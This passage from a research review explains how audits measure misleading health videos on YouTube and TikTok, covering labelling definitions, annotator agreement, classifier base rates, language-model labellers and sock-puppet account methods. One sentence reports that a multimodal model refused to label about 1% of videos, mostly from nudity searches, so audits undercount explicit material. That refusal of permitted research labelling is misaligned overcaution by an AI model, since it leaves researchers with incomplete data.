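Ranking by engagement makes sense if people's behaviour reveals what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) question that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, even though the guest may have wanted it taken away.

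Their model divides a viewer into two decision-makers. System 1 acts on impulse, while system 2 reflects and holds the viewer's real preferences. After each video, system 1 goes straight on to the next one with probability *p*. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. After each video, there is also a probability *q* that further videos still have value to system 2. While they do, each is worth *v* on average, and after that they are worth nothing to it. Watching any video means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the viewer could have done with the time.

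From these assumptions, the average visit works out as

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the viewer = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W · p/(1 − p)

In each line, the part with *q* covers the videos the viewer wanted on reflection (system 2), and the part with *p* covers those the viewer then watched on impulse.

Suppose *q* is 0.8, *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1. If *p* is 0.5, the viewer watches six videos on average and gains 1.5. If YouTube finds more compulsive videos and *p* rises to two thirds, the viewer watches seven and gains only 0.5. If *p* reached 0.75, the viewer would watch eight and lose 0.5. System 2 can foresee this loss, so the viewer stops visiting. A company that judged its changes by visit length would see improvement until the viewer quit.

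Longer visits can also be good for viewers. If YouTube raises *q* by finding videos that system 2 values for longer, people stay longer and gain more from their visits. Even if the company cares only about viewers' happiness, it cannot use visit length alone to distinguish these visits from long ones that are not good for viewers.

The theory does not distinguish true videos from false ones. It applies to a parent who stays up watching frightening videos about vaccines and regrets it the next day, but not to a patient who finds a false cancer cure and is glad of it, because what that patient watches matches what they would want on reflection.

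Milli and colleagues tested how far engagement-based ranking departs from people's preferences on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten chosen by Twitter's ranking and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but valued its political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18).

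The researchers then made each person a new list of the ten tweets they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's list, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ranking health videos by stated preferences might similarly remove those that annoy a viewer but keep the false ones that the viewer agrees with.

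The experiment shows that engagement ranking can change what people see, in addition to the effect of which accounts they choose to follow. It covered tweets rather than videos and did not study health claims. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from when they built the new lists, whereas a platform has millions.

### Demand and supply

Viewers and creators could produce much of the same pattern without the recommender. Some people look for videos that question vaccines or promise cures. Milli and colleagues note that people often reach politically extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links on other websites. People who distrust vaccines may find videos that question them the same way.

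The timing of views fits this explanation. In Tizzani and Mejova's data, strongly anti-vaccine videos typically reached 90% of their views in 18 days, compared with 32 days for strongly pro-vaccine videos. The difference shrank from 44% to 20% when the researchers adjusted for total views. Loyal subscribers who watch new videos quickly would produce this pattern, but so would a recommender that promoted a video briefly. Tizzani and Mejova did not observe recommendations and say they cannot identify their effect.

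Who makes the videos matters because organisations and individual creators tend to take different positions on vaccination. Among the channels that Tizzani and Mejova checked by hand, 69% of organisations' videos favoured vaccination and 11% were strongly against it. Individual creators posted more videos strongly against vaccination (25%) than strongly for it (19%). According to *Analysis of the Anti-Vaccine Movement in Social Networks* (2020), the most-watched vaccine videos on YouTube told personal stories and drew more views than those of health agencies.

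The apparent advantage of false claims may therefore come from the personal stories told alongside them. A hospital could benefit too if it let its patients tell their stories. This is consistent with the finding that, when all the creators were health professionals, likes per view did not depend on the strength of the evidence.

The recommender may contribute even if demand and supply also play a part. Someone may search for one anti-vaccine video and then watch five more because YouTube put them in the up-next list. If creators of misleading videos tell more personal stories, a system that rewards stories will favour their videos, whatever makes those stories appealing. To separate these causes, researchers need to keep the viewers the same and change the ranking, as Milli and colleagues did.

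## What counts as misleading health content and how audits label it

Researchers disagree about which health videos count as misleading. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) cites a review that found 75 different definitions of misinformation and related terms in health research.

### Six overlapping terms

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, define misinformation about science as claims, stated or implied, that are "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time". The definition leaves out the speaker's intent because it is hard to establish. It also leaves out harm, partly because researchers still disagree about how much harm misinformation does.

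Disinformation is false information spread by someone who knows it is false. A supplement seller who posts a video about a made-up cure spreads disinformation, and a customer who believes the video and reposts it spreads misinformation. The video is the same in both cases, so audits usually label videos by their claims, not by what their makers believed.

Some audits define pseudoscience more broadly than the word suggests. In *It is just a flu*, Papadamou, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) labeled a video pseudoscience if it contradicted the scientific consensus, rested on beliefs that nobody could disprove, put forward hypotheses that nobody had tested scientifically, or offered conspiracy theories that explained events as the secret plots of powerful people. Their examples included astrology and meditation.

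A conspiracy theory is a kind of explanation, and it can be true. Hussein and colleagues give the Watergate scandal and MKUltra, the CIA's secret mind-control programme, as examples. They therefore audited only theories that the evidence clearly refutes. Many false health claims involve no plot. For example, someone can believe that orange juice cures cancer without thinking that anyone is hiding it.

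Only YouTube can decide which videos break its rules and which are borderline. Its *Medical misinformation policy* bans content that poses "a serious risk of egregious harm" by contradicting local health authorities on how to prevent or treat specific conditions. When YouTube rewrites the policy, what counts as rule-breaking or borderline changes too. YouTube used to judge videos against World Health Organization guidance as well, and had a separate category for videos that deny a disease exists.

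### Five hard cases

Suppose a mother says in a video that her son had a fever after a vaccination and received an autism diagnosis a year later. Even if all of this happened, the video is misinformation under the National Academies' definition if it implies that the vaccine caused the autism. In their review, Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez went further and included health claims based on anecdotal evidence. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), an audit of TikTok searches about breast cancer, counted personal experience only if the video promoted a harmful, unsupported claim or encouraged people to avoid standard care.

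A cardiologist might tell viewers that a supplement lowers blood pressure and cite a real trial with 20 participants. If larger trials found no effect, the claim contradicts the weight of the evidence. If nobody has run a larger trial, the claim goes beyond the evidence without contradicting it, and may or may not meet the National Academies' definition. The pseudoscience label also fits poorly, because someone did test the hypothesis. The video would then count as misleading only under a definition that includes claims without adequate evidence.

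Videos that debunk a myth can be harder for software to label than for people, since they use many of the same words as videos promoting it. Papadamou and colleagues classed debunking videos as science if the myth concerned science. Hussein and colleagues gave them a separate label, which also covered mockery, such as a clip of the comedian Bill Maher throwing 9/11 conspiracy theorists out of his show.

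When health guidance changes, auditors must decide whether to judge a video by what was known when it was posted or by what is known when people watch it. According to the National Academies, scientists at first agreed that COVID-19 spread through surfaces and later agreed that it spread through the air. A video that argued for airborne spread before the consensus shifted would have counted as misinformation at the time, although it was right. Accurate videos can also become outdated. Experts argued for decades over whether breast cancer screening should start at 50 or earlier, and the US task force that issues the guidelines settled on 40. An old video recommending 50 may now mislead viewers, even if it matched official advice when it was made. Jamie and colleagues listed outdated medical information among their examples of misinformation, which means judging a video by what is known when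 people see it. That makes sense for an audit of what YouTube recommends, but it is an unfair way to judge the person who made the video.

The claim that a herb stops hair loss may well be false, but a video making it probably breaks no YouTube rule. In 2023 YouTube explained that it decides which conditions and treatments its rules cover by considering the risk to public health, whether health authorities have published guidance, and how prone the subject is to misinformation. Hair loss poses little risk to public health. An audit that counted only videos that break YouTube's rules would miss such claims, and YouTube could improve its audit results by narrowing the rules.

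### Paid annotators and researchers

Papadamou and colleagues collected 6,649 videos in August 2020 on COVID-19, vaccines, masks and the flat-Earth theory. They recruited 992 annotators through Appen, a company that supplies paid online workers. Three people labelled each video as science, pseudoscience or irrelevant, at three cents a label, or about $600 in total.

The annotators often disagreed. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for the matches that people would get by chance:

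κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each label 10% of videos as misleading. If they labelled at random, they would agree on 82% of the videos (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which means they achieved half of the possible improvement over random labelling.

For the paid annotators, kappa was 0.14. The researchers then dropped the 915 videos on which all three annotators had chosen different labels. This raised kappa to 0.24 by removing the worst disagreements, and probably many of the hardest cases, but the remaining labels were no better than before. The researchers took the majority label for each remaining video, which gave 1,325 videos labelled as pseudoscience and 4,409 others.

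The entrance test may have been part of the problem. Annotators had to label at least three of five test videos correctly, and someone guessing at random among three labels would pass about one time in five. But the majority labels were much more accurate than one would expect from the low kappa. When the paper's first author labelled 600 of the remaining videos, the majority labels scored 0.92 for both precision and F1. Precision is the share of flagged videos that deserve the flag, recall is the share of deserving videos that get flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. A majority of three can be right even when individuals often err. However, the check compared the annotators with only one person and left out the 915 most disputed videos.

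Hussein and colleagues labelled the videos themselves. Six people first labelled the same 25 videos, discussed their disagreements and expanded a three-point scale to nine values. The new scale separated videos about the theory under study from those about other conspiracy theories, and included values for foreign-language videos and videos nobody could classify. Two of the researchers then independently labelled 158 videos, with a kappa of 0.80. They divided the rest between them, so only one person judged most of the 2,943 videos. In the final count, 462 videos promoted a conspiracy theory, 501 debunked one and 1,980 were treated as neutral.

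The two kappas are not strictly comparable because the studies used different scales and numbers of labellers, but a gap this large probably reflects real differences in the work. The researchers had agreed on rules through discussion, while the paid annotators worked from written instructions. The researchers also had an easier task because they had already chosen theories known to be false and only had to decide whether a video supported one. The paid annotators had to decide whether a video's content was scientific. Labelling a video's stance works well for a known myth but doesn't help with a new claim that nobody has checked.

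Experts can judge harder claims, but they are slow. For *MythTriage* (Jung, Mittal and colleagues, 2025), six clinical researchers labelled 310 YouTube videos for eight myths about opioid addiction, such as the idea that medication merely replaces one drug with another. Their agreement was 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and they took about three minutes per video. At that speed, one expert would need over 8,200 hours to label the 164,085 videos the study collected from recommendations.

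### Why an accurate classifier can mostly be wrong

Most large audits therefore train software to label videos. Papadamou and colleagues' classifier was a neural network that used each video's title, description, tags, transcript and top 200 comments. It had an accuracy of 0.79 and an F1 score of 0.74. These scores are less impressive than they look, because 77% of the videos in the data were not pseudoscience. A program that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of 0.77 and an F1 score of about 0.67, assuming that the published F1 score averages the two categories, weighted by size, as the identical figures for recall and accuracy suggest.

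When misleading videos are rare, even a much better classifier can be wrong about most of the videos it flags. The table applies a hypothetical classifier, which flags 90% of misleading videos and wrongly flags 10% of the others, to two sets of 10,000 videos. One is from a test set in which 23% are misleading, as in Papadamou and colleagues' data, and the other is from a home feed in which 2% are.

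| | Test set (23% misleading) | Home feed (2% misleading) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading videos | 2,300 | 200 |
| Misleading videos flagged | 2,070 | 180 |
| Other videos flagged | 770 | 980 |
| Share of flagged videos that are misleading | 73% | 16% |
| Misleading share according to the classifier | 28% | 12% |

The classifier is 90% accurate in both columns, but on the home feed about five of every six videos it flags are not misleading. This happens because the 9,800 videos that aren't misleading produce many more false flags than the 200 misleading ones produce correct flags. An audit that relied on its flags would report that 12% of the feed was misleading, six times the true figure.

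These errors also make differences between accounts look smaller. If 10% of a second account's feed were misleading, the classifier would flag 18% of it. The second account would receive five times as many misleading videos as the first, but the audit would show only about one and a half times as many.

Papadamou and colleagues dealt with this by having the first author check every video the classifier flagged. In the home feed example, a person would watch 1,160 videos instead of 10,000 and throw out the 980 wrong flags. The audit would report 180 misleading videos, or 1.8%. That is a lower bound, because nobody checks the 20 misleading videos the classifier missed.

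To find out how many they had missed, the researchers checked a random 10% of the unflagged videos and found that 98% were correctly labelled. The remaining 2% matter because the audit found that only 1.9% of videos on the home feed of a browser with no account were pseudoscience. If the classifier missed another 2% there, the true share was about twice as high. The 1.9% is a lower bound only if the reviewer's judgement is sound, since a reviewer with too broad a definition of pseudoscience would confirm flags that others would reject.

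### Language models as labellers

Since about 2024, researchers have increasingly used large language models for this labelling, because they need instructions but little or no labelled training data. In Jung and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GPT-4o had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.87 against the clinical experts' labels, depending on the myth. Because running it on all 164,085 videos was too expensive, the researchers trained a small model on its labels and sent only the difficult videos to GPT-4o. The combined system had F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.86. It did worst on the myth that physical dependence is the same as addiction, two things that many speakers may confuse without noticing. The researchers had picked the test videos to cover the different labels evenly, so more of the system's flags would probably be wrong in a collection where myths are rare.

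The base-rate problem also affects language models. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, tested a Japanese model on 74 long health videos, 64 of them false or misleading. Given full transcripts, the model classified 90.5% of the videos correctly and missed one of the 64, but it labelled six of the ten accurate videos as false. Ten videos are too few to measure an error rate well, but if the model had the same error rates on the home feed in the table, about 97% of the videos it flagged would be accurate.

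When the transcripts were summarised first, which reduces computing costs, the model made the opposite error and missed 32 of the 64 false videos. The summaries contained fewer emotional and hesitant phrases and a higher proportion of technical and institutional terms. Wake and colleagues suggest this made false videos look more coherent and authoritative. One researcher assigned all the labels, and the test left out opinion videos, which are the hardest to judge.

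Agreement between automated and human labels varies a lot from one audit to another. Jamie and colleagues found a kappa of 0.75 between human labels and those of a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, but on only 50 videos. The model labelled each video from a single screenshot, so it could miss anything said or shown at another moment. It wrongly flagged three of the 31 harmless videos, or nearly 10%. It flagged 6% to 7% of results for clinically worded searches, so some of those flags may be errors. Its false-positive rate must have been lower than 10% for searches about patients' own stories, because it flagged only 3% to 4% of those results.

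The same study shows why agreement between models is weak evidence that their labels are correct. Two other models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.87) more than either agreed with people (0.73 and 0.64). Both missed about a third of the videos that people had labelled as misinformation, so they may have made the same errors.

The lowest figure comes from *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026), which compared four models' labels with those of native speakers on 300 videos from France, Italy and Sweden. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.42 when given eight frames from each video along with the caption and transcript, and 0.17 with text alone. The labels covered 13 kinds of harm, including nudity, gambling and disordered eating, so the result shows how hard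 it is to label short videos but is little evidence about false health claims in particular.

When Saffari and Pierri uploaded whole videos instead of frames, the same model's labels produced harm rates 3 to 12 percentage points higher. The model also refused to label about 1% of the videos, most often those from searches about nudity and sexual content, so an audit that relies on it will undercount some of the most explicit material.

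These studies mostly used small, cheap or older models, so their scores don't show the best that language models can do. The studies also show that researchers need to test a model on the same kinds of videos, in the same proportions, as the audit will collect. Jamie and colleagues recommend language models for measuring overall rates and for sorting videos before people check them, but not for removing videos automatically.

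### Why estimates range from 20% to 87%

Jamie and colleagues cite the review by Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez for the figure that between 20% and 87% of health content on social media contains misinformation. The studies measured different things, so the wide range doesn't mean that researchers are unsure about one underlying number.

Misinformation rates differ between studies partly because the studies cover different subjects. Suarez-Lledo and Alvarez-Galvez found the highest rates in studies of smoking products and of drugs such as opioids and marijuana, and the lowest in studies of medical treatments. Rates can also differ by subject within a single study. In Jung and colleagues' data on opioids, nearly 20% of YouTube search results supported a myth, but the share was 36% among videos about kratom, a drug that sellers falsely promote as a safe alternative to opioids.

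Researchers also use different criteria. Li, Ai and Hassan (2025), in *A Survey of Information Disorder on Video-Sharing Platforms*, found that 142 of 296 studies were reviews of medical videos, in which professionals scored the quality of the information with standard tools such as DISCERN. A video can score low without making a false claim, so a study that counts low-scoring videos as misleading will report a higher share of misleading videos than one that counts only falsehoods in the same sample.

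The choice of videos may matter most. Jamie and colleagues ran all their searches in the same week of May 2026 and labelled the results with the same model. The share of misinformation was about 3% for searches such as "women sharing chemo stories", 54% for searches about alternative medicine, and 93% for "natural ways to reduce breast lump". Any of these figures could be defended as the share of breast cancer content on TikTok that is misleading.

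Some collections were not designed to measure prevalence. In Wake and colleagues' test set, 86% of the videos were false or misleading, close to the top of the published range. But the researchers had asked workers to find examples of false and accurate videos, kept only the long ones and removed the opinion videos, so the 86% doesn't measure how common false or misleading videos are on YouTube.

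Even with the same videos and labels, the misinformation rate depends on which results researchers count in the total. Jamie and colleagues found misinformation in 21.8% of the search results about cancer, but in 17.4% of all the results their accounts received. The lower figure describes what a person searching would see, since it includes results that weren't about cancer.

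## How an audit with automated accounts works

Besides labels that identify misleading videos, researchers need a record of what YouTube offers to different viewers. They can collect this record in several ways.

### Types of audit

In classic studies of discrimination, researchers send pairs of testers who differ in one respect, such as race, to apply for the same flat or job. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed studying internet platforms in a similar way and set out the main types of audit. The table lists the six methods that the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research organisation, described for regulators.

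| Method | What auditors do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the platform's source code | Companies rarely disclose it, and behaviour also depends on data |
| User survey | Ask people what they saw | People misremember, and answers can't show causes |
| Scraping audit | Collect the platform's pages with a program | Auditors change nothing about the viewer, so causes are hard to identify |
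| API audit | Request data through the platform's official interface for programs (API) | The platform decides what the interface returns |
| Sock-puppet audit | Use programs that pose as users | Programs may not behave like people |
| Crowdsourced audit | Collect what volunteers see | Volunteers differ in many ways at once |

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that auditors often cannot find the patterns they look for by reading a system's source code, because those patterns arise from what the system learns to maximise.

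Automated accounts let researchers control what a viewer does, although volunteers provide the most realistic data. Ricks and McCrosky (2022) gave YouTube viewers a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's controls at random. But volunteers could also press YouTube's buttons themselves or keep watching similar videos. To prevent such uncontrolled behavior, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) tested the same controls with automated accounts in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024), a study of abortion videos on YouTube, similarly notes that data on real viewers cannot clearly separate the algorithm's effect from other influences.

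Automated accounts, or sock puppets, give auditors more control but are less realistic than real viewers. Auditors usually train each account on a chosen set of videos first, as Hussein and colleagues did, but some skip this step. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) sent browsers with no history to YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign and let autoplay choose the next four videos. That design can show what YouTube recommends to a new viewer, but not how it responds to a viewer's habits.

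### Setting up the accounts

Papadamou and colleagues studied how watch history changes the amount of pseudoscience that YouTube shows. They created three Google accounts, each registered as a 30-year-old woman, with different names and verified phone numbers. They used one account to watch science videos, one to watch pseudoscience, and one to watch both. They also used a browser that was not signed in and, where possible, YouTube's API.

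The researchers first tried to find out how many videos an account must watch before YouTube personalises its recommendations. They picked a pseudoscience video about COVID-19 as a reference and recorded the ten videos YouTube recommended beside it. A new account then watched a different COVID-19 pseudoscience video, returned to the reference video and recorded its ten recommendations again. They repeated this until all ten recommendations had already appeared in earlier rounds, which happened after 22 videos.

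This procedure detects when YouTube stops recommending new videos, which may not be when it has learned the viewer's interests. Suppose YouTube ignored watch history and drew ten recommendations each round at random from a fixed pool of 100 videos. The set of videos already seen would keep growing, so a round with ten repeats would typically come after about 18 rounds. The researchers also used only one reference video. The exact threshold matters little for their results, because they had the accounts watch 100 videos, but other auditors have relied on it. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, cited the figure of 22 when they chose to train their accounts on 32 videos.

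Papadamou and colleagues built the watch histories from the most popular science and pseudoscience videos in their labelled collection. The accounts watched half of each video. The researchers kept this proportion constant because they did not know how YouTube uses viewing time.

YouTube's recommendations also change for reasons unrelated to watch history, as BuzzFeed News reporters found in 2019. To limit this variation, Papadamou and colleagues ran the same searches on all accounts at the same time. They sent all traffic through one location in the United States, used the same browser and operating system throughout, and blocked advertisements. Between runs, they deleted everything an account had watched or searched for since its training, so that one run would not affect the next.

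### Recording what YouTube offers

For the home feed, each account opened YouTube 50 times, ten minutes apart, and recorded the top 30 videos. For search, each account looked up terms such as "anti-vaccination" and "flat earth" 50 times and recorded the top 20 results.

To measure the recommendations shown beside a video, the researchers used random walks. An account searched for a topic and watched a video picked at random from the top 20 results. It then picked one of the first ten recommendations at random, watched that, and continued for five steps. Each account made 50 walks per search term. The researchers didn't count the starting video, since it came from search. The shares of pseudoscientific videos they reported are probably slightly low, because their classifier missed some.

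To judge whether two accounts really differed, they used Fisher's exact test. Suppose account A received n videos, of which a were pseudoscience, and account B received m videos, of which b were pseudoscience. If watch history made no difference, the a + b pseudoscience videos would fall to the two accounts at random. The probability of this particular split would be

P = C(n, a) · C(m, b) / C(n + m, a + b)

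where C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from n. The test adds the probabilities of all the splits that are no more likely than the observed one. The researchers called a difference significant if this total, the p-value, was below 0.05. For example, if each of two home feeds contained 200 different videos, and 20 were pseudoscience in one and 4 in the other, the p-value would be about 0.001.

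### Results by place

The table gives the percentage of distinct videos that were pseudoscience in December 2020.

| | Science account | Pseudoscience account | Account with both | No account | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home feed | 2.4 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 1.9 | – |
| Search: COVID-19 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Search: anti-vaccination | 10.0 | 18.0 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 13.4 |
| Search: anti-mask | 4.8 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
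| Search: flat Earth | 15.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Walks: COVID-19 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Walks: anti-vaccination | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Walks: anti-mask | 0.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Walks: flat Earth | 3.1 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

These figures come from Papadamou and colleagues' summary table, which differs from their text in two places. For the science account, the text gives 18.0% for the flat-Earth search and 1.9% for the anti-vaccination walks. The table's 15.0% for the flat-Earth search is probably right, because they also report that this account got 10.0% pseudoscience from the anti-vaccination search and 5.0 points more from the flat-Earth search.

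Watch history made the clearest difference on the home feed. The pseudoscience account received about five times the share of pseudoscience videos that the browser with no account did, a significant difference. The science account received about as little as the browser.

In the anti-vaccination search, the pseudoscience account's share was 8 points higher than the science account's. Compared with the browser with no account, the science account's share was 5 points lower and the pseudoscience account's was 3 points higher. Search shares were higher than home feed shares partly because the researchers searched for the names of the movements. A parent who types "are vaccines safe" might get very different results.

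The COVID-19 searches returned no pseudoscientific videos for any account. Papadamou and colleagues saw this as a sign that YouTube's measures against COVID-19 misinformation were working, at least in search. The walks still led to a few pseudoscientific videos, including for the browser with no account.

The percentages for the walks are small, but each walk has five steps. If every step carried the same risk, the pseudoscience account's 3.6% rate for anti-vaccination would mean that about one walk in six reached at least one pseudoscience video (1 − 0.964⁵ = 0.17), compared with about one in 29 for the browser with no account. The researchers repeated the walks in April and May 2021 and found slightly less pseudoscience for the flat-Earth topic and little change for the others.

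The API's results did not differ significantly from those of the browser with no account. That suggested researchers could use the API, which is easier to automate, to study what YouTube recommends to people without a watch history.

### Small counts and single accounts

Papadamou and colleagues counted each distinct video once, even if it appeared on all 50 visits, so their percentages don't measure how much of a viewer's recommendations would be pseudoscience. If a home feed showed the same three pseudoscience videos on every visit, next to 27 others that changed each time, pseudoscience would fill 10% of every page but make up only 3 of the 1,353 distinct videos, or 0.2%.

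Counting distinct videos also leaves small numbers for search, because searches keep returning the same results. The anti-mask figures of 4.8% and 9.5% are consistent with one and two pseudoscience videos out of 21. If those were the counts, the science and pseudoscience accounts differed by a single video. Three videos can't be split more evenly between two accounts, so Fisher's test would give a p-value of 1. The researchers reported significance tests for the home feed and the walks, but not for differences between accounts in search.

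They also had only one account for each watch history, so the 50 repetitions show how much one account's recommendations vary, but not how much two accounts with the same history would differ. Platforms often test new features on some of their users, so identical accounts can get different recommendations. Partly for this reason, Chandio and colleagues ran at least eight identical accounts at the same time for each setting they tested. Differences between identical accounts probably don't explain the home feed gap of 9.8% against 1.9%, but they may explain the smaller gaps.

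### Whether scripts pass for people

Papadamou and colleagues' accounts chose their next video at random and, as far as the described procedure shows, never liked a video or subscribed to a channel. Few people's last 100 videos are all pseudoscience, as these accounts' were, so the audit measured how YouTube responds to an extreme viewer.

Google did not ban or flag any of the accounts, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that they went undetected. A website can serve different pages to suspected bots without telling them. Opening videos without mouse clicks is one sign of automation that detection software can look for. Chandio and colleagues compared accounts that clicked on videos with accounts that loaded the video addresses directly, and found no significant difference in recommendations. However, both kinds were automated, so YouTube could have detected both and treated them alike.

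*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) routed its accounts through home internet addresses in the United States, matched their time zones and languages, and checked them against several bot detectors before the study began. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran its programs on machines inside the country and used each account only once so that no earlier activity could carry over.

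Such precautions cost money. Chandio and colleagues paid Google $8 a month for each account and needed a separate account for every path they followed, because each video an account watches changes its later recommendations. YouTube listed at least 40 recommendations beside each video, so following every path for ten steps would have taken about 10 quadrillion accounts. They instead followed five paths from each starting point.

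### How design choices change the answer

Audits of YouTube have often contradicted one another. According to Chandio and colleagues, some found that YouTube promotes popular videos over niche ones, while others found that it promotes niche and extreme ones. Chandio's team set out to test whether the auditors' methods could produce such differences.

The researchers trained accounts either on fringe videos, which averaged 25,000 views, or on popular videos about the same topics, which averaged 5.9 million. Each account then started from a fringe seed video with 7,100 views or a popular one with 3.8 million, and followed recommendations for ten steps. The researchers recorded how popular the recommended videos were, how many different channels they came from, and how similar their subjects were. To measure the effect of a setting, they compared accounts that differed in it and subtracted the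 differences between identical accounts.

The seed video mattered more than the watch history. Switching the seed changed the average views of recommended videos by 1.5 million to 2.9 million, depending on the training. Switching all 32 training videos changed the average by 0.8 million to 1.8 million. These estimates rely on only one seed of each kind, so the effects might differ with other videos. But the result fits the findings of Liu and colleagues, whose accounts each watched 40 political or antitheist videos in August 2022. Watching them raised the share of such videos on the home feed, though never above half, and had much less effect on the recommendations beside a video.

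In Papadamou and colleagues' walks, the accounts started from a random search result, and the pseudoscience account's search results contained more pseudoscience. The starting video was left out of the count, but it still influenced what YouTube recommended next. Some of the difference between accounts may therefore come from where they started.

An audit's result also depends on the length of the walk. Videos recommended at the first step had 13.7 million views on average, compared with 6.0 million at the tenth. Recommendations also became concentrated in fewer channels, falling from the equivalent of 24 equally common channels to the equivalent of 9. An auditor could therefore conclude after one step that YouTube favours popular videos, but after ten that it leads viewers into a niche.

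Other choices made little difference. Signed-in accounts received recommendations similar to those given to browsers that YouTube could recognise only by their cookies, the small files that websites store on a computer. Watching half of each training video gave about the same results as watching all of it. The 95% confidence interval ruled out an effect on average views larger than about 0.3 million, which supports Papadamou and colleagues' decision to watch half. The comparison between half and a quarter was less precise and could not rule out an effect of 1.5 million views, about as large as the smaller effect of changing the seed.

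Deleting an account's watch history changed its recommendations, which is necessary for auditors who reuse accounts. Chandio and colleagues did not check whether an account with its history deleted gets the same recommendations as a new one. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes the result as comparable to a private browsing session.

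Chandio and colleagues suggest that differences in method may explain why two political audits, by Haroon and colleagues in 2022 and Ibrahim and colleagues in 2023, reached opposite conclusions about which way the algorithm leans. The audits differed in their seeds, the proportion of each video watched and the handling of accounts. Chandio and colleagues did not repeat either audit, but their own results suggest that the proportion watched is an unlikely explanation, which leaves the seeds and the handling of watch history. They measured popularity, channels and subjects, so their study does not show how much each choice of method changes the share of misleading health videos.

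An audit's results can also change because the platform changes. Mosnar, Tibensky and Skurla (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier audits that used automated accounts. They had to adjust the original methods and found that the results often held only for a short time. Papadamou and colleagues' second round of walks suggests that their findings lasted four or five months, but it doesn't show that they still hold.

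### The faults of YouTube's search interface

Auditors often use YouTube's API to collect videos for labelling, training accounts or starting walks. Papadamou and colleagues used it to collect their labelled videos, taking the first 200 results for each search term and ten recommendations for each result. YouTube removed the API's recommendation function in 2023, so researchers can no longer repeat that step or the study's comparison of the API's recommendations with a browser's.

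YouTube's API still has a search function, but it is unreliable. *Forgetful by Design?* (Rieder, Padilla and Coromina, 2025) tested it by running searches on eleven subjects every week for six months from April 2024. Because the API returns at most 500 videos per search, the study ran a separate search for each possible publication date.

A search for "obesity" sorted by relevance, the default, returned 157,398 videos, but only 33% mentioned the word in their title, description or tags. The same search sorted by date returned 44,737 videos, of which 77% mentioned it. A health researcher who used the default order without filtering the results would label mostly irrelevant videos.

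Older videos also disappeared from the results while remaining on YouTube. For "Ukraine war" and "mukbang" (videos of people eating large meals), the API returned about 450 videos per day of publication for the most recent 20 days, about 130 a day for the 40 days before that, and 20 or fewer a day for earlier dates. Even among the ten most-viewed videos in a search on the 2024 European elections, only five still appeared ten weeks later. A researcher who searched today for the vaccine videos of December 2020 would find a small fraction of them and might conclude that there had been few.

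Repeating a search soon afterwards did not return the same videos either. The first of three weekly searches for mukbang videos from the same seven days returned 2,407 videos. The second returned 775 of those and 1,510 new ones. Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, found the same problem with historical topics. He ran identical searches on six topics every five days for twelve weeks in 2025. For most topics, less than half of the videos in the final set were also in the first. The exception was the Higgs boson, the smallest topic, and Efstratiou recommends dividing broad subjects into narrow searches.

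These faults most harm studies of prevalence, which need a complete or random sample of the videos on a subject. They do less harm to audits that record what a browser shows, since those measure YouTube's choices directly. But auditors who pick their seed videos through the API may start from an unrepresentative selection of recent videos, and others may be unable to reproduce it. Rieder and colleagues recommend searching soon after the period of interest and repeating each search. Researchers can also avoid the API. *TubeCensus*, for example, is a dataset of YouTube channels assembled from nearly two decades of pages saved by the Internet Archive, and it covers the creators of at least 30% to 36% of all YouTube content.

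### AI agents as simulated viewers

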